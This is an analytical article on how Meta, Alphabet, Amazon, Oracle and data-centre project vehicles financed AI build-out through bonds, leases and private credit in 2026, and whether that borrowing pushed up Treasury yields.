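Spreads rose much further in the autumn. On 3 November Meta sold $15 billion of dollar bonds in five parts. The bonds due in 2031 and 2033 have coupons of 5.85% and 6.25%, according to Reuters' *Meta raises $15 billion in five-part US bond sale* (2026). The 30-year bonds paid 2.2 percentage points more than Treasuries. That spread was 0.3 points less than the banks had first suggested, but nearly 0.9 points more than Meta paid in April, according to 金融界's *Meta拟发行150亿美元跨境债 认购订单达发行规模3.9倍* (2026).

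Meta's 30-year bonds yielded about 7.5%, according to DoNews' *Meta发行150亿美元优先票据，AI融资成本上升* (2026). Software generated that brief, but the figure is consistent with Treasury yields. The 10-year Treasury yielded 4.94% on 30 October, and in early December the 30-year Treasury yielded 0.35 points more than the 10-year. Adding that difference and Meta's spread to the 10-year yield gives 7.49%.

This is the most likely deal behind AFP's report that Meta had paid more than 7% to borrow. Meta itself issued the bonds. A yield that high would be less surprising from a project vehicle, a separate company that borrows to own a data centre and leases it to a technology company. Moody's rates Meta's own debt Aa3, its fourth-highest grade.

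Orders for the dollar bonds peaked at $58 billion, or 3.9 times the amount sold, compared with 3.8 times in Meta's April sale. To attract a similar level of interest, Meta had to pay a much wider spread than it had six months earlier, even though the sale was smaller.

The cover ratio is even more misleading for Meta's first euro bonds, which it sold the next day. Investors ordered €53 billion of them, a record for a company in Europe, and Meta sold €9 billion. Two days earlier, Alphabet had sold €6 billion of euro bonds and received orders for just over €17 billion. Meta's cover ratio was 5.9 and Alphabet's 2.8, yet Meta paid spreads 1.39 to 1.5 times as wide as Alphabet's at similar maturities, as Ehsan (2026) calculates in *Meta Paid 1.4 Times What Alphabet Did to Borrow in Euros*.

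The higher spread probably helps explain the larger order book, because investors want more of a bond when it pays well for its risk. Buyers may also have wanted the bonds because they didn't yet own any of the company's euro debt. A high cover ratio therefore shows that a company can sell its bonds at the spread it is offering, but not that the spread is low.

Euro spreads are measured over swap rates, a benchmark for fixed-rate lending in euros, so they are not directly comparable with spreads over Treasuries. The table compares the two companies' bonds with the closest maturities.

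| | Meta | Alphabet |
|---|---|---|
| Amount sold | €9 billion | €6 billion |
| Yield on bonds due in 2038 (Meta) and 2039 (Alphabet) | 5.43% | 4.89% |
| Spread on bonds due in 2044 (Meta) and 2045 (Alphabet) | 2.63 points | 1.85 points |
| Moody's rating | Aa3 | Aa2 |
| S&P rating | AA-, negative outlook | AA+, stable outlook |

At matched maturities, Meta's yields were 0.27 to 0.77 percentage points higher than Alphabet's. On the €7.5 billion of Meta's bonds that have an Alphabet equivalent, the difference is €20 million to €58 million a year. In *Meta borrows €9bn in euros, at up to 6.4% until 2065*, Rijo (2026) puts the interest on the whole euro sale at about €479 million a year.

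The war can't explain this gap, because both companies borrowed in the same currency in the same week. Meta had given investors reasons to be more cautious. Its free cash flow had fallen to negative $2.12 billion, and S&P had put a negative outlook on its rating on 30 October, meaning a downgrade had become more likely. Meta had also expanded its plans to sell shares, which could raise as much as $97.5 billion. New shares make bondholders safer, but investors may have taken the plan as a sign of how much money Meta expected to need.

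Meta's spread was widest on its longest bonds. Its euro bonds due in 2031 pay 4.3%, including a spread of 1.03 percentage points, and those due in 2065 pay 6.4%, including a spread of 3.33 points. Subtracting the spreads leaves benchmark rates of about 3.3% and 3.1%, so the longer bonds cost Meta more only because investors charged a wider spread to lend to it for 39 years instead of five. Ehsan suggests that investors charge most for the years in which returns on AI are hardest to forecast. Some of the difference is probably less specific to AI, since few investors want any company's euro debt for 39 years.

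By the autumn, investors seemed to be charging even the strongest hyperscalers more, not just Meta. Alphabet's 19-year euro bonds had a spread of 1.85 points, compared with 1.08 points over swap rates on the 18-year Swiss franc bonds that Amazon had sold in May, although Alphabet has the stronger rating. The comparison is rough because the currencies differ, but the gap is more than three quarters of a point.

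### Treasury yields and spreads compared

The table lists the dollar and euro bond sales by date. It uses the coupon as the yield where the coupon is known, because companies set the two very close together. The cover ratios use peak orders for the whole sale. The yield and spread for Amazon's March bonds are estimates, as are Meta's April spread and Alphabet's August spread on its 2056 bonds.

| Date | Issuer | Size | Bond due | Yield, % | Spread, percentage points | Cover ratio |
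|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Amazon | $15 billion | 2065 | 5.55 | 0.85 | 5.3 |
| February 2026 | Alphabet | $20 billion | 2066 | 5.75 | Under 1 | – |
| 10 March | Amazon | $37 billion | 2036 | 4.8 to 5 | 0.75 | 3.4 |
| 10 March | Amazon | $37 billion | 2066 | – | 1.2 | 3.4 |
| April | Meta | $25 billion | 2056 | – | 1.3 | 3.8 |
| 7 July | Amazon | $25 billion | 2066 | – | 1.25 | 2.5 |
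| 6 August | Alphabet | $25 billion | 2036 | 5.45 | – | 4.6 |
| 6 August | Alphabet | $25 billion | 2056 | 6.375 | 1.1 | 4.6 |
| 2 November | Alphabet | €6 billion | 2045 | – | 1.85 over swaps | 2.8 |
| 3 November | Meta | $15 billion | 2056 | 7.5 | 2.2 | 3.9 |
| 4 November | Meta | €9 billion | 2044 | – | 2.63 over swaps | 5.9 |

Higher Treasury yields account for somewhat more than half of the increase in Alphabet's 40-year borrowing costs between February and August. Its 30-year bonds yielded 6.375% in August. Amazon's guidance in March put 40-year spreads 15 basis points above 30-year spreads, and adding that difference to Alphabet's yield gives about 6.5% for 40 years, roughly 0.75 percentage points more than in February. Alphabet's spread over Treasuries rose by about 0.3 points, from just under 1 to between 1.25 and 1.3, and the remaining 0.45 points or so came from Treasury yields.

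For Meta, the spread over Treasuries mattered more than the rise in Treasury yields. Between April and November, a wider spread added nearly 0.9 points to the cost of a 30-year bond. The 10-year Treasury yield was 4.35% at the end of March, 4.67% in late May and 4.94% at the end of October. If the 10-year yield in April was between the first two figures, and the 30-year yield rose by a similar amount, Treasuries added 0.3 to 0.6 points. The spread would then account for 60% to 75% of the increase.

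Even these shares overstate the war's role if the whole Treasury part is counted as its effect, because Treasury yields also rose for other reasons after March. The spread part is less connected to the war. Spreads widened across the whole market in March, but the later increases were concentrated in companies selling a lot of debt to pay for AI. Meta would have paid about 6.6% on its 30-year bonds in November, instead of 7.5%, if its spread had been the same as in April.

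## Leased data centres, private lenders and weaker borrowers

A hyperscaler can also get a data centre without selling bonds by renting one from a separate company that borrows the money. Higher rates matter more to such a company than to Alphabet or Amazon, because it may have only one building, one tenant and a lot of debt. Higher rates also matter more to Oracle, which agreed to pay up to 8.65% on new bonds in November, and to the smaller cloud companies that rent out AI chips.

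### How a project vehicle works

The BIS described the usual arrangement on 16 March. A group of investors sets up a company to buy or build a data centre and puts in part of the money as equity. The hyperscaler typically takes a minority stake. The company borrows the rest through a private placement, a sale of debt to a few chosen lenders, mainly private credit funds and other institutions. The hyperscaler signs a long lease, or a long contract for the site's power and computing capacity, and may also give guarantees. The company uses the rent to pay its lenders.

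This turns a large upfront payment into rent over many years and keeps most of the debt off the hyperscaler's balance sheet. The BIS calls it "shadow borrowing" because a long lease is an obligation much like debt. In February, Moody's counted $662 billion of leases that had not yet begun, about three times what the hyperscalers had raised from bonds by early September. That comparison somewhat exaggerates the hidden debt, since rent also covers interest and the sponsors' profit.

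Suppose a data centre costs $10 billion. The sponsors put in $2 billion, and the vehicle borrows $8 billion at 6.5%, to be repaid in equal annual payments over 20 years. It pays its lenders $726 million a year. If the hyperscaler's annual rent is $850 million after running costs, $124 million is left for the sponsors. At an interest rate of 7.5%, the lenders would get $785 million and the sponsors $65 million. The extra percentage point raises the annual loan payment by 8% and cuts the sponsors' income by almost half.

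Who bears a war-driven rise in rates depends on when it happens. If rates rise before the hyperscaler signs the lease, the sponsors will ask for more rent, so the hyperscaler pays more even though it borrows nothing itself. If rates rise after the signing but before the vehicle has fixed its interest rate, the sponsors bear the cost. Once the rent and the interest rate are both fixed, a rise costs neither side anything until the vehicle has to borrow again.

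### What the tenant owes if it leaves

A hyperscaler that leaves before its lease ends normally still owes the remaining rent. If it leaves when the lease ends, it owes only what it has guaranteed, and the lenders depend on the vehicle finding a new tenant or a buyer. This matters most when the lease ends before the debt is repaid. If the lease in the illustration lasts ten years, the vehicle still owes $5.2 billion, or 65% of what it borrowed, when the lease ends.

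A guarantee can cover some of that. Suppose the hyperscaler has promised that, when it leaves, the data centre will be worth at least $4 billion, but the vehicle can sell it for only $3 billion. The hyperscaler pays the missing $1 billion. The lenders lose $1.2 billion instead of the $2.2 billion they would have lost without the guarantee, and the sponsors lose their whole stake. If the guarantee covered all the debt, the hyperscaler would be nearly as exposed as if it had sold the bonds itself.

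A hyperscaler is likely to owe the most under such a guarantee when it can least afford to pay. Tenants leave when they need less computing power, and if other companies also need less, the empty data centre will sell for little.

### Construction loans and refinancing

A data centre earns no rent during construction, so developers often use a floating-rate bank loan and add the interest to the debt. If the vehicle in the illustration draws its $8 billion evenly over two years, it owes $4 billion on average, and an extra percentage point costs it $80 million before the building opens. But the Federal Reserve's overnight rate was only a quarter of a point higher in early December than before the war. A rise of that size would cost $20 million even if it lasted the full two years. Developers who had counted on the rate cuts that investors expected at the start of the year lost more than that.

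The sponsors have to replace the construction loan with long-term debt when the building is ready, and the rate on that debt follows long-term yields, which rose by more than a percentage point. If the rent is already fixed, the sponsors pay the extra interest themselves.

A vehicle may also have to borrow again later. Suppose its loan is due after five years, but its annual payments are set to repay the debt over 20. It would then have to refinance the remaining $6.8 billion while the rent stayed the same. At 9% interest, the annual payment over the remaining 15 years would be $847 million, almost equal to the rent. At a higher rate, the vehicle could not pay its lenders unless the sponsors added money.

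A vehicle with a reliable tenant would get into financial trouble only if its interest rate rose by 2.5 points, five times the rise in the 10-year Treasury yield in March. The oil shock alone would not raise the rate that much, but wider credit spreads could. Demand for the Texas financing linked to Meta was already weak in the summer, and Oracle's cost of borrowing for about ten years rose by 2.8 points between September 2025 and November 2026.

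### Withdrawals from private credit funds

Private credit funds make loans that last for years, but many of them let small investors ask for their money back every quarter, up to a limit. A fund that gets many requests can keep repayments from its borrowers, borrow from a bank or sell loans, though it may be hard to sell them quickly at a good price. The fund also has less money for new loans, so a developer may have to pay more or wait, even if nothing is wrong with its own data centre.

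Small investors were already pulling money out of big private lenders such as Blue Owl and Blackstone in the second week of the war, according to a column in The Information, a technology news site. The column described the withdrawals as the main sign of weakness in AI finance, but said the war had little to do with them. Investors were worried about the cost of the AI build-out and about the funds' loans to software companies that might lose business to AI.

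That explanation fits the timing, because investors were already worried about software businesses in February, before the first strikes. The same worry hurt Salesforce's bond sale in March. Fear of inflation is a less obvious reason to leave these funds, since many private loans have floating rates and pay more when short-term rates rise. The Information, however, expected higher rates to strain the funds. Floating-rate borrowers have to pay the extra interest, and some of them may fail.

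The two risks partly offset each other. Some software companies may not repay their loans if AI succeeds, while data centres may lose their tenants if it disappoints, so a fund that lends to both is less likely to lose on both at once. But worry about either risk can lead the fund's investors to ask for their money back.

### Oracle's debt

Oracle owed $125.3 billion at the end of August. In its September results, Oracle (2026) reported interest expense of $1.43 billion for the quarter, 55% more than a year earlier. Operating income grew by a similar 57%, so interest was 21% of operating income, about the same share as a year before. Oracle was paying about 4.5% a year on its average borrowings, so much of its debt must date from times when it could borrow more cheaply.

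The cash on Oracle's balance sheet rose from $31.3 billion to $36.4 billion between May and August, contradicting an October AFP report in The Straits Times that listed cash reserves that "shrink every quarter" among the company's warning signs. But Oracle raised $19.9 billion in those three months by selling new shares. Without that money, its cash would have fallen by about $15 billion.

Oracle's customers also helped finance it by paying in advance. Its free cash flow for the quarter was −$5.4 billion, including $11.4 billion of advance payments that Oracle classifies as having a "significant financing component". In effect, these customers lend Oracle money and are repaid in computing power. Without their payments, free cash flow would have been −$16.8 billion. The $125.3 billion of borrowings does not include these payments.

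On 2 November Oracle priced $10 billion of new bonds with coupons of 7% to 8.65%, according to EconoTimes' *Oracle Prices $20 Billion in Stock and Senior Notes for Nov. 4* (2026). The table compares these with Oracle's September 2025 coupons, listed in Simpson Thacher's *Oracle Completes $18 Billion Senior Notes Offering* (2025), and with the rates Meta paid a day after Oracle priced its new bonds. Meta's 30-year figure is a yield rather than a coupon.

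| Approximate term | Oracle, September 2025 | Oracle, 2 November 2026 | Meta, 3 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | – | 7.00% | – |
| 5 years | – | 7.45% | 5.85% |
| 7 years | – | 7.85% | 6.25% |
| 10 years | 5.20% | 8.00% | – |
| 20 years | 5.875% | 8.65% | – |
| 30 years | 5.95% | – | 7.5% |

Higher Treasury yields explain at most about a third of the increase in Oracle's 10-year borrowing cost. The 10-year Treasury yield rose by just under one percentage point between its low on the eve of the war and 30 October, while Oracle's coupon rose by 2.8 points. The rest of the increase came from a wider credit spread. Meta borrowed when Treasury yields were almost the same and paid 1.6 points less than Oracle at the two maturities both companies issued.

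The average coupon on the new bonds is about 7.8%, so Oracle will pay $777 million a year on them. The bonds increase its debt by 8% and its interest bill by about 14%. If the March oil shock added half a percentage point to the coupon, it accounts for $50 million of the $777 million.

Oracle had more reason than its rivals to worry about its credit rating. Oracle (2026) committed to keeping an investment-grade rating when it announced its funding plan for the year in February. If it lost that rating, some lenders might have to sell its debt.

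Investors can insure against a default with a credit default swap, in which the buyer pays a yearly fee and the seller covers the loss if the borrower defaults. The BIS found that as hyperscalers borrowed more, these fees rose most for those with lower ratings. The fee should be close to the credit spread on the same company's bonds, because an insured bond is similar to a Treasury. Oracle's 10-year bonds had a spread of about 3 percentage points in November, so insuring $10 million of its debt would cost around $300,000 a year.

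If bondholders recovered 40% of their money after a default, a spread of 3 percentage points would cover the losses from a 5% chance of default each year. The true chance is probably well below that, since part of the spread compensates investors for uncertainty and for taking more debt from a company that had already sold a lot of it.

### Oracle's limit on new funding

Oracle changed its fundraising plans several times in 2026. In February it expected to raise $45 billion to $50 billion during the calendar year, half from shares and similar securities and half from one bond sale. It did not expect to sell any more bonds that year.

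Oracle's capital spending reached $55.7 billion in the financial year that ended in May, above a target of $50 billion. Over the same 12 months it raised $43 billion of debt and only $5 billion of equity, according to Pulse 2.0's *Oracle*. In June it said it would raise nearly $40 billion in the next financial year, including a $20 billion share sale it had already announced. Its shares fell 5% after hours, according to Reuters' *Oracle's AI spending for 2026 exceeds forecast, raising worries over growing debt* (2026).

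On 28 October Oracle said it would raise no more than $20 billion of new money from capital markets during its investment period, which runs through financial year 2030, on top of the $20 billion of shares it had sold over the summer. It expected to raise half from equity and half from debt. Five days later it raised the full amount by selling $10 billion of bonds and $10 billion of shares. The bond sale departed from what Oracle had said in February but fitted its June plan to raise $40 billion, the total of the summer and November sales.

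Oracle's limit does not apply to refinancing, so Oracle can replace old bonds as they mature, though probably at much higher rates. The limit also covers only capital markets, so it does not restrict leases. Oracle's long-term liabilities for operating leases, a common form of rental contract, rose from $26.6 billion to $30.6 billion over the summer. Oracle expects to meet its other needs with credit from suppliers, advance payments and hardware that customers provide.

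Whether Oracle can keep to the limit depends on its forecasts. 信報財經新聞's *甲骨文料2030年營收達2250億美元 股價飆逾12%*, a Hong Kong report on the company's investor day, says Oracle expects free cash flow to turn positive in the second half of financial year 2028 and to exceed $30 billion the year after. Oracle also expects net debt to be less than 3.5 times its adjusted earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation in financial year 2029.

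That debt target is not demanding if it counts only borrowings. At the end of August, Oracle's borrowings minus its cash were about twice its earnings on this measure, with that quarter's earnings annualised. Either Oracle also counts leases as debt, or the target allows far more borrowing than the new limit does.

Oracle's share sale was expensive as well. The company sold 86.2 million shares (Oracle, 2026) at $116 each, 11.2% below the previous Friday's close. At the Friday price, it could have raised the same $10 billion with almost 10 million fewer shares. The sale added about 3% to Oracle's share count, whereas Alphabet's sale in the third quarter was worth about a third of one percent of the company.

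Still, a missed payment looked unlikely soon. At the end of August, Oracle had $37 billion of cash and securities, compared with $7.6 billion of borrowings due within a year. In September it told analysts that it would spend at most $70 billion of its own cash on capex in the financial year, according to 华尔街见闻's *甲骨文电话会* (2026), a Chinese report on the results call. It had already spent $18 billion of that. If its operations bring in cash only at the previous year's rate, excluding advance payments, Oracle would have about $13 billion left in May 2027 after paying for capex, dividends and maturing debt. At the latest quarter's rate, it would have about $28 billion.

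### Specialist cloud companies

Some smaller companies that specialise in renting out AI computing power paid more than 9% to borrow, according to AFP. They have less to fall back on than Oracle, which still earns about $20 billion a year from software support contracts. The 10-year Treasury yield was about 5.3% when AFP published its report, so lenders were charging these companies at least 3.7 points or so above it. The war added half a point in March, a small part of a 9% rate.

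For a company whose main asset is chips, a shorter chip life is a greater danger than a 9% interest rate. Repaying $1 billion over five years takes $257 million a year at 9%, which is 11% more than at 5%. Replacing the chips after five years instead of six costs more than that.

Oracle reported good news for these companies in September. Its management said that customers had renewed or replaced every chip contract that expired in the latest quarter at prices 20% above the original ones, although most of the chips were at least four years old. This is Oracle's own account, and computing power was scarce at the time. If these renewals are typical, chips are better security for a loan than a five-year life implies.

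### How trouble at one borrower could spread

Mark Malek, chief investment officer at Siebert Financial, told AFP that trouble with Oracle's debt "could trigger contagion" across AI finance. He thought even a moderate slowdown in construction, some delayed projects or disappointing revenue could shock financial markets. In late September the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the British financial system, warned that "the risk of a sharper correction persists". It was particularly concerned that doubts about the pace of AI development or adoption could reduce expected earnings.

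AFP also mentioned a possible delay at a huge data centre project in New Mexico. Oracle's managers replied in September that neither this site nor one in Wisconsin would affect their forecasts for the financial year ending in May 2027. Their reply did not cover the following year, when Oracle expects its free cash flow to turn positive. A long delay would postpone revenue when the company was trying to manage without new money from investors.

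If Oracle failed to pay, its bondholders would lose money, and the owners of the data centres it rents could lose their income and fall behind on their own loans. The BIS notes that banks provide credit lines to project vehicles, so banks could also bear some of the losses. Funds that had lost money would probably lend less. Refinancing might then become expensive even for vehicles with creditworthy tenants, and hyperscalers might have to pay out on guarantees at the same time.

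Investors already treated the weaker AI borrowers as connected. *Oracle Rallies 6% as $20 Billion Stock and Bond Sale Clears Funding* (Moadel, 2026) reported that Oracle's shares rose 6% the day after it priced its shares and bonds. CoreWeave, the best-known specialist cloud company, gained 7%, while Microsoft gained only 2%. One day's prices are weak evidence, but if relief about Oracle can lift CoreWeave's shares by 7%, bad news about Oracle could presumably lower them by as much.

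The usual reply is that long leases protect the lenders. The BIS notes that some vehicle debt has features of investment-grade debt, because the lenders have a claim on the data centre and an investment-grade hyperscaler has guaranteed part of what they are owed. The argument is good when the tenant is Microsoft or Alphabet, because either could pay the rent on a half-empty data centre for years. As long as the tenant kept paying, a fall in the building's value would not matter to the lenders.

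A lease gives lenders less protection when Oracle is the tenant, because its safety depends on the company paying the rent. In November, bond investors wanted 3 percentage points more than Treasuries yielded to lend to Oracle for about ten years. Oracle in turn depends on its own customers, who had signed contracts worth $664 billion by the end of August. In February, it named OpenAI and xAI among its largest customers. A lender to a data centre that Oracle rents may therefore depend on whether an AI developer can keep paying Oracle, even though Oracle signed the lease.

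## Whether AI borrowing itself raises interest rates

The March reports blamed the war for the higher interest rates facing technology companies. On 16 September, a reporter asked Fed chairman Kevin Warsh why the 10-year yield had been rising, and he gave three reasons: a stronger economy, the war, and hyperscalers raising money in the bond market. "The competition for capital is real," he said, as Roytburg (2026) reported in *Warsh says AI hyperscalers are part of why borrowing costs are up*. If he is right, the hyperscalers caused part of the rise in their own borrowing costs.

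Warsh did not mention the federal deficit, which Roytburg says most bond investors give as the explanation. But Warsh thinks the Fed should leave fiscal policy to Congress, so the omission is only weak evidence that the deficit doesn't matter.

### How company bonds can push up Treasury yields

A pension fund that owes money decades from now wants long-term bonds, and it can buy them from the Treasury or from Amazon. TwentyFour Asset Management's *How hyperscaler issuance is reshaping the Treasury curve* describes a hyperscaler's sale of $5 billion to $6 billion of 30-year bonds as direct competition with Treasuries for these buyers. If enough buyers choose Amazon, the government has to offer a higher yield. Economists call this crowding out, though the term usually refers to government borrowing that displaces private borrowing.

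Over 12 months, private foreign buyers spent more on US corporate bonds than on Treasury notes and bonds, a net $390 billion compared with $329 billion, according to Yardeni Research figures in Axios' *Big Tech's borrowing binge gives Treasury bonds competition* (2026). The figures don't show how much of the $390 billion would otherwise have gone into Treasuries.

Company bonds also add to the interest-rate risk, called duration, that investors have to hold. When yields are around 5%, a small rise lowers the price of a 30-year bond about twice as much as the price of a 10-year one, so $1 billion of 30-year bonds carries about as much duration as $2 billion of 10-year notes. Investors want a larger term premium when they have to hold more duration.

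Before the war, Wall Street forecast about $300 billion of AI-related investment-grade bonds in 2026. In *How AI debt financing impacts duration supply and interest rates*, Dallas Fed economists De Vere, Ramaswamy and Searls calculated that these bonds could carry as much interest-rate risk as $360 billion of 10-year notes, because so many of them were long-term.

They also identified two less visible additions. Private lenders usually want a floating rate, but data centre owners usually want a fixed one. An owner can therefore borrow at a floating rate and sign an interest-rate swap, paying a bank a fixed rate and receiving a floating one. This gives the bank a position much like a bondholder's, and it can offset the risk by selling Treasuries. Market participants told the economists that such swaps may have added the equivalent of $50 billion of 10-year notes in the last quarter of 2025.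 BNN Bloomberg reported that the Treasury sold $540 billion of 10-year notes in a year, so the swaps were a significant addition if the anecdotal figure is right.

Hyperscalers may also add interest-rate risk to the market by displacing other borrowers. Banks and other financial firms sold 38% of investment-grade bonds in 2025. They typically use swaps to turn their fixed-rate debt into floating-rate debt, which takes interest-rate risk out of the market, while hyperscalers mostly keep the fixed rate. If a hyperscaler's bond replaces a bank's bond of the same size and maturity, investors have more interest-rate risk to absorb even though the amount of debt stays the same.

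De Vere and colleagues looked for signs of the swaps in market prices. Extra Treasuries and extra swaps should both raise 30-year yields relative to 10-year ones, but extra Treasuries should raise Treasury yields relative to swap rates, while extra swaps should lower them. The gap between 30-year and 10-year yields had become more sensitive to all three of their measures of the term premium. The gap between Treasury yields and swap rates had become less sensitive to two of the measures and slightly more sensitive to the third. These results fit their account but aren't firm enough to estimate the size of the effect.

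Heavy investment could raise rates even if the companies borrowed nothing. When Alphabet spends its own cash on a data centre, it has less to keep in Treasuries or in the bank. If businesses want to invest more and nobody wants to save more, real interest rates rise until people save more or businesses drop some projects.

AI investment can push up yields even though banks create new deposits when they lend. Lending doesn't create more electricians or transformers, so if AI construction uses up spare capacity, prices rise and the Fed has more reason to raise rates. *Big Tech Debt and UST Yields*, from the economics newsletter ACEMAXX-ANALYTICS (2026), rightly objects to the simplest version of the argument, which assumes a fixed pool of savings. It also says that AI investment competes for labour and energy, and for investors' willingness to hold long bonds.

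### AI debt compared with government debt

The Japanese bank Nomura estimates that technology borrowing equals 25% of the Treasury's bond issuance, five times the previous year's share (Mark, 2026, *AI borrowing is getting so big it's pushing Treasury yields higher*). Other comparisons give lower figures, mainly because they count different things.

| Comparison | AI or technology borrowing | Government borrowing | Ratio |
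|---|---|---|---|
| De Vere and colleagues, forecast for 2026 | $360 billion in 10-year equivalents | About $2.9 trillion in 10-year equivalents | One eighth |
| AMRO, January–September 2026 | $160 billion of dollar debt from five companies | $800 billion of 10-, 20- and 30-year securities | One fifth |
| Nomura, August 2026 | Technology borrowing | Treasury bond issuance | One quarter |
| Hyperscaler bonds by early September, against the deficit | $223 billion | About $2 trillion for the fiscal year | One ninth |

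The deficit is the best measure of how much new government debt investors have to absorb, because much of what the Treasury sells replaces maturing debt. Nearly all of the hyperscalers' borrowing was new. At the pace of the first eight months, they would sell about $325 billion of bonds in a year, equal to 16% of the deficit. Existing federal debt totals $40 trillion (Ma, 2026, *AI hyperscalers issuing a flood of bonds are 'reverse crowding out'*).

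These ratios may understate AI debt's role in the rise in yields. The deficit was about as large before the war, when the 10-year yield was below 4%, and a rise is better explained by what changed. FT Alphaville, the Financial Times' markets blog, found that hyperscalers accounted for about half of the year-over-year increase in gross duration supply, as ACEMAXX-ANALYTICS reports. FT Alphaville still concluded that their borrowing was too small to be the main cause of higher Treasury yields, since the Treasury market was growing faster than the corporate bond market.

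### The AMRO study of announcement days

The best direct evidence comes from an analysis by Leilei Lu and Fan (Dora) Xia, economists at AMRO, which released it in November. They used daily data on US financial markets from January 2023 to October 2026 to compare days when any of the five hyperscalers announced bonds with all other days.

Lu and Xia left out two Microsoft bond exchanges, in which a company gives investors new bonds for old ones. They also left out two announcements made on the same day as major economic data, because the data could have moved yields. The table shows the results for the remaining 14 bond issues, as reported in Newsroom America's *AI Bond Boom Lifts US Treasury Yields, AMRO Analysis Finds* (2026).

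| Measure | Average extra rise on announcement days, basis points |
|---|---|
| 10-year Treasury yield | 3.8 |
| Real yield | 3.1 |
| Inflation compensation | Not statistically significant |
| Term premium | 2.5 |
| Expected short-term rates | Not statistically significant |

The real yield accounts for about four fifths of the rise. If yields are instead split into expected short-term rates and a term premium, the term premium accounts for about two thirds. Lu and Xia conclude that investors wanted more compensation for holding long bonds, and may also have raised their estimates of how much investment the AI boom would need. They found little evidence that the announcements made investors expect more inflation or stricter Fed policy.

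The pattern is more convincing than the size of the effect, because 14 days is a small sample. If the 10-year yield typically moves by 6 basis points a day, the average of 14 ordinary days would miss the true average by about 1.6 basis points, so the real effect could plausibly be anywhere from less than 1 basis point to about 7. A single day with an unusual rise of 14 basis points would add 1 basis point to the average.

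Companies also prefer to announce on calm days, when investors may be selling Treasuries anyway to buy riskier assets. Leaving out days when economic data is released doesn't remove that problem.

On 10 March, the day of Amazon's $37 billion bond sale, the 10-year yield rose by as much as 6 basis points, to 4.16%, and Deutsche Bank analysts thought company bond sales had added to the pressure, according to Ma (2026), in *U.S. debt is competing with a record supply of corporate bonds*. President Trump had just hinted that the war might end soon, which should have eased the fear of inflation that had been raising yields. The rise despite his hint makes the bond sales a more plausible cause. But a move of 6 basis points is not unusual, and companies other than Amazon sold more than $28 billion of bonds that day.

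Multiplying 3.8 basis points by the number of sales does not give a sound estimate of the total effect, because the effect of one announcement may fade before the next. The calculation would give 23 basis points for the six large sales that account for nearly all of the $160 billion of dollar debt in the first three quarters of 2026, and 53 for all 14 issues in the study.

Dealers' hedging is one reason to expect the effect of AI borrowing on interest rates to fade. The custody bank BNY's *Hyperscaler issuance tests long-end UST demand* explains that when companies issue bonds, banks and dealers often sell Treasuries to offset the interest-rate risk of the bonds they take on. They can buy the Treasuries back once investors have bought the new bonds. AMRO's economists cite BIS research suggesting that the effect is short-lived.

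However, investors often expect a large bond sale weeks ahead. Treasury yields may then rise before the announcement, and the study would miss that part of the effect. It would also miss any rise caused by an Alphabet investor call that increases the year's spending plan, because investors would expect more bonds before any were announced.

Lu and Xia also checked settlement days, when buyers pay for the bonds, and found only small and insignificant movements in Treasury yields. If buyers were selling Treasuries at the last minute to raise the cash, yields should rise on those days. But investors know the settlement date in advance, so the result is only weak evidence against crowding out.

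The study covers only bonds sold by the five companies themselves. *Building AI on credit*, a BIS bulletin (Eren, 2026), reports that a growing share of AI investment relies on long-term debt and complex off-balance-sheet arrangements. A private loan to a separate company set up for a project can add to the demand for long-term funding without appearing among the study's 14 announcements.

### Who buys the bonds, and what they sell

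Some Wall Street forecasts for all investment-grade bond issuance in 2026 were as high as $2.25 trillion. In January Apollo's Torsten Slok asked who would be the "marginal buyer" of the hyperscalers' bonds, meaning the investor whose extra purchases absorb the extra supply. He pointed out that Treasury yields would rise if those buyers would otherwise have bought Treasuries, while mortgage rates would rise relative to Treasury yields if they would otherwise have bought mortgage bonds.

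No source gives a full answer. BNY saw investors moving from Treasuries to company bonds at the margin, but found overall demand for Treasuries still resilient. Two days after Amazon's March sale, the Treasury sold $22 billion of 30-year bonds to solid demand. But higher yields help attract buyers, so solid demand at an auction is not evidence against crowding out.

Bank of America estimated in August that the surge in corporate bond issuance had added roughly 0.3 percentage points to the 10-year yield during the year. Mark attributes the whole increase to AI borrowing in one place but to all corporate issuance, including AI, in another, in which case AI's share is smaller. Mark gives no method for the estimate, so it is much weaker evidence than the AMRO study, although it measures the total effect, which is the more important question.

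By a rough calculation, AI borrowing accounts for 0.14 to 0.19 points of Bank of America's estimate. Companies sold about $1.36 trillion of investment-grade bonds through July, about $290 billion (27%) more than in the same months of 2025. By Vanguard's count, the hyperscalers sold $132 billion of bonds in those months, and Nvidia and SpaceX together sold another $50 billion. Even if none of these companies had sold bonds in the same months of 2025, the hyperscalers would account for at most 46% of the growth, and the whole group for at most 63%. Applying those percentages to the bank's estimate gives the range. The true figure could be somewhat higher because AI borrowers sell longer-term bonds than most companies.

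PIMCO thinks the effect was smaller, at least in the spring. The 10-year yield rose about 51 basis points between 27 February and late May, and PIMCO's analysts attributed 38 of those to expected Fed policy and 13 to the term premium. If extra bonds raise yields mainly through the term premium, AI debt can hardly have added more than 13 basis points by then, unless something else was lowering the premium.

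PIMCO also found that other companies were selling relatively few 30-year bonds, which left investors more room to buy hyperscaler debt. Excluding hyperscalers, 30-year bonds made up less than 10% of new investment-grade supply, the lowest share in several years. The average duration of the main bond indices was also well below its post-pandemic peak, so investors were not yet holding an unusual amount of interest-rate risk in corporate bonds.

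The PIMCO estimate depends on the model, and the Fed's market staff gave the term premium a larger role in March. The estimate also doesn't rule out an effect from AI investment, because if a building boom strengthened the economy, its effect on rates would be counted under expected Fed policy. In another note, PIMCO says AI capital spending may be contributing to higher real rates, but it sees little evidence that AI bonds are crowding out Treasuries.

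Ed Yardeni, the head of Yardeni Research, argues that crowding out explains why spreads had barely widened in 2026 even though companies were selling record amounts of bonds. In his view, the market had adjusted through higher Treasury yields instead. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called AI companies "almost yield-agnostic" because they expect such high returns, Ma reports. That is a reason to expect a large effect, because if AI companies keep borrowing as yields rise, other borrowers have to pay more or borrow less.

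Yardeni's premise fits the corporate bond market as a whole better than it fits the hyperscalers. MSCI's *The Limits of AI Debt as a Driver of Treasury Yields* (2026) reports that the hyperscalers' spreads had been moving towards ordinary investment-grade levels since the autumn of 2025. As their bonds become less like Treasuries, they compete less directly with them for buyers. Meta's 30-year spread of 2.2 points in November, after Yardeni wrote, is a strong example, because it shows that investors were making Meta itself pay for much of the extra supply.

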